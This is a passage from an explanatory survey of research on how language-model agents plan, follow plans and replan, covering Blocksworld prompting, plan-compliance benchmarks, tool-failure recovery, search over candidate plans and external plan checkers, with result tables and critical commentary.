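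Reasoning also let models carry out many more steps in a single turn. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions, while DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These 2025 results suggest that execution errors limit a model much less when it can write out its working.

A model can also fail to apply a correct procedure that its prompt explains. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this on a very easy kind of Blocksworld problem, in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single tower. The worked examples used towers of two or three blocks, and the test problems had up to 20. The table gives the percentage of 261 problems solved.

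| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Examples that explain why each action is allowed | 15.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Examples of a method for all Blocksworld problems | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| Examples of building a tower from the table | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

With every prompt, accuracy dropped sharply as the towers grew beyond those in the examples, although the procedure stayed the same. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns and hadn't learned the procedure. The table gives weaker support for their other claim, that only very specific prompts help, because the general method did nearly as well as the specific one for two of the models and better for Claude 3 Opus.

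They found a similar drop in accuracy when models had to simplify long arithmetic expressions, even though the models they checked got all 118 possible one-digit steps right. They took this as evidence that accumulating errors didn't cause the drop. But a model that always gets a step right in isolation may be less accurate at the same step in a long text, as the running-total experiment later showed.

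The three models in the table date from 2023 or 2024, and none is a reasoning model. Later models are much better at Blocksworld, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the general method in a test with far larger problems, so the best models can now apply such a procedure well beyond a handful of blocks. But these later tests don't repeat the experiment, because their prompts didn't teach the method. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, supplying the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi didn't help reasoning models from early 2025.

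### Agents that depart from their plans

An agent has more chances to drift from its plan because it may take dozens of actions and read their results. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes a search agent that submitted its final answer before doing the investigation it had planned.

Oota and colleagues measured how often agents follow their written plans in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*. An agent wrote a plan, which stayed in its prompt while it chose one action at a time. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out every step in the planned order, allowing extra actions in between. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed.

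| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen 3.6 35B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena (websites) | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

On ALFWorld, agents followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Part of this decline comes from the test itself, because missing one step counts as failure and longer plans have more steps to miss. The automated check is also imprecise. Two people who judged 100 of the runs agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, and the check agreed with them about as well.

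Oota and colleagues found that putting a plan in the prompt, which agents were free to ignore, changed their success rate by only −2.4 to +4.4 percentage points across 12 combinations of model and benchmark. They also tried software that made the agent carry out a fixed plan in order. In nine of the 12 cases, this worked better than just having the plan in the prompt, but on WebArena it lowered DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 47.2% to 37.2%. An agent can have good reason to depart from its plan when a website isn't what it expected.

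Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied agents that received a plan from someone else. They examined 21,120 attempts by four models to repair software faults. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, patch the code, and test the patch. They scored each attempt for the share of phases the agent carried out, for their order, and for whether the agent stuck to the planned kinds of activity:

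compliance = (phases × order × focus)^(1/3).

An agent that went straight from finding the code to patching it would score 0.5 for phases, 0.5 for order and 1 for focus, which gives a compliance of 0.63.

Deviating from the plan wasn't always a mistake. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy faults and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Without the plan, each model repaired between 11 and 34 faults that it had failed to repair with the plan, though most of these gains proved to be due to chance. In the cases Liu and colleagues examined, the agent often wrote a reproduction test because the plan required it, got the test wrong, and then spent its time trying to pass it.

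Overall, though, all four models repaired fewer faults without the plan. These included two DeepSeek models that often failed to follow it, so a plan can help even when an agent only partly follows it. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success for all the models, which suggests that agents sometimes lose track of a plan as their context fills up.

Liu and colleagues also report that a poor plan is worse than none. GPT-5 mini, for instance, did much worse when the plan left out testing the patch. But DeepSeek-R1's results are weak evidence for this claim, because its formatting errors weren't specific to bad plans. It wrote tool calls in the wrong format on 349 of 497 tasks when the researchers removed the reproduction phase, and on 413 tasks when they only added a summary at the end.

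### Carrying on after a step fails

A plan that was right at the start can become wrong because a tool breaks or the agent learns something new. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave agents 400 tasks that required several software tools, then made one or more of the tools fail. A tool with a visible fault returned an error message, while one with a hidden fault returned a normal-looking result with wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock. Temporary faults disappeared when the agent tried again, but permanent ones required it to find another way to do the task or, if there was none, to stop. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with and without a prompt that warned of possible failures.

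| Model | No fault | Visible, temporary | Visible, permanent | Hidden, temporary | Hidden, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.3 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.8 | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |

The warning almost eliminated the effect of temporary errors on Claude, so it evidently could recover from them but often didn't unprompted. Permanent faults are a better test of replanning because retrying doesn't help, and success with them stayed far below the rate without faults. Scores for hidden faults were low for a different reason, which is that an agent that doesn't notice a wrong result has no reason to change its plan. Newer versions have since replaced both models, so the exact figures are out of date.

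*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents revise plans when they don't have to notice the problem themselves. In its 307 household tasks, the agent learns of a constraint only when it proposes something that violates it. For example, an agent might propose ironing a suit and learn that there is no iron, then propose another hot appliance and learn that the user is worried about high heat. The new plan has to satisfy both constraints.

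On average across ten models, 17.9% of tasks ended without a plan that met all the constraints, mostly because the model kept violating constraints it already knew about. The rate was about 10% for GPT-5 and 9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their overall accuracy was much lower than these failure rates alone would suggest, at 67.8% and 34.5%, because a plan also had to be practical, safe and likely to work. For these two models, then, failing to use feedback was a smaller problem than proposing poor solutions.

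### Replanning after feedback

The obvious remedy for a failing plan is to revise it as results come in. Xiong and colleagues call a fixed plan brittle because it can't adapt in this way, and their multi-level model plans one step at a time. Oota and colleagues compared an agent that had to follow its original plan with one that could update the remaining steps after each result. The table gives success rates in percent, with the fixed plan first and replanning second.

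| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen 3.6 35B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 55.6 → 63.3 | 55.0 → 66.2 | 51.5 → 55.0 |
| Mind2Web | 4.8 → 5.3 | 3.6 → 3.2 | 14.7 → 11.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37.2 → 39.5 | 30.3 → 23.9 | 24.7 → 17.0 |
| WebArena | 37.2 → 38.9 | 36.4 → 31.5 | 29.0 → 36.4 |

Replanning helped in seven of the 12 cases, including all four with DeepSeek-V4. It lowered the other two models' success rates on software faults by 6 to 8 points. Each revision can replace a good plan with a worse one, so replanning probably helps most when the model can detect whether its plan needs to change.

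A revised plan can work better without matching human plans more closely. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), one round of replanning made agents complete substantially more of their subgoals, even though the share of steps that perfectly matched human plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. The agents had explored the website by then, so they could write plans that suited it.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, tested how far ahead an agent should plan when it can't see everything, using a nine-room building whose layout the agent had to discover. One version guessed the missing connections, planned all the way to the goal, and replanned whenever a move failed. The other planned only as far as the agent had seen. Both succeeded about equally often, but the version that guessed made many more failed moves.

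When the agent had statistics on which rooms were usually next to each other, planning all the way to the goal took about 40% fewer calls to the language model than planning from observations alone. Without the statistics, the saving was small. The agents also treated the statistics almost as facts, which would be risky if the statistics were wrong. A long plan that includes guesses therefore makes sense when a failed move would do little harm, and a short plan is better when a mistake could do damage.

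An agent can recover from a failure by editing only the part of the plan that failed. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that does this in simulated household tasks and keeps the steps already completed. It recovered as often as a system that rewrote the entire plan, with 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer calls to the language model.

### Searching over several plans

Replanning doesn't help if the first plan leads to a dead end that the agent can't get out of. Suppose a model has to make 24 from 2, 5, 6 and 8, using each number once. If it starts with 8 × 6 = 48, it can reach 24 by dividing by 2, but the 5 is left over. No other continuation from 48 works, so the model has to go back and start differently, for example with 8 − 5 = 3, 6 + 2 = 8 and 3 × 8 = 24.

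*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) argues that an ordinary chain of thought is badly suited to such problems because it encourages a single line of reasoning without alternatives or corrections. A single step in this puzzle can have as many as 48 options. This criticism applies less to reasoning models, which have learned to write out one approach, abandon it and try another.

Tree of Thoughts (Yao et al., 2023) uses a program outside the model to run the search. The model proposes several possible next steps and judges how promising each partial solution is. The program continues from the best ones and can return to an earlier point if they fail. This helps with a bad early choice only if the model can recognise that the choice was bad. In the puzzle, the model would have to judge that 48, 2 and 5 can't make 24, which itself takes some lookahead.

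Oota and colleagues tested a simpler kind of search in which the agent wrote several complete plans, carried out each one, and had a language model choose the best result. Because this gives the agent more attempts, they compared it with three independent runs without a plan, with the best result chosen in the same way. Search still did better by 12 to 38 percentage points on ALFWorld and by 15 to 23 points on WebArena. On Mind2Web, the difference was smaller and depended on the model. An agent couldn't use this method to book three sets of flights and then choose one, for instance, because it only works if the agent can undo its actions or practise in a copy of the environment.

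### Checkers and classical planners

A language model may misjudge its own plan, so another remedy is to have a separate program check it. In Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo design, the model proposes a plan, and external checkers either accept it or report what is wrong so that the model can try again. This approach raised o1-preview's success from 24% to 98% within seven rounds in the earlier test on long Blocksworld problems.

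The feedback seems to have contributed more than the extra attempts. If o1-preview had made seven independent attempts at each problem, each with a 24% chance of success, it would have solved about 85% of them (1 − 0.76⁷). That estimate is too high, because some problems were harder than others, and retrying helps less on those.

A checker can also test individual actions as the model writes the plan. *SAGE* simulates each part of a household plan and rejects actions whose conditions aren't met, such as taking an object out of a closed cupboard. In the simulator, 71% of its steps succeeded, compared with 60% for methods without the check. These percentages are for steps, not completed tasks, and a plan can fail to reach its goal even if every action in it is permissible.

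Another option is to let a search program write the plan, as *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* does for sequences of tool calls. Even on tasks where the language model never wrote an invalid plan, the search program did better by 9.8 percentage points. Its advantage was largest when one action depended on another, as when a phone can't send a message until its mobile service is on. But the search ended without a plan or hit a limit in 11% of turns, while only 4% of GPT-5 mini's turns ended with an invalid plan.

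Checkers and classical planners both need an accurate formal description of the problem. If the language model writes that description, it can make mistakes in the description instead of in the plan. In the building experiment by Huang and colleagues, some agents wrote a formal description of the rooms for a classical planner to use. One version did worse than the others even with the complete map, because the model failed to update the agent's position in the description and the planner therefore started from the wrong room.
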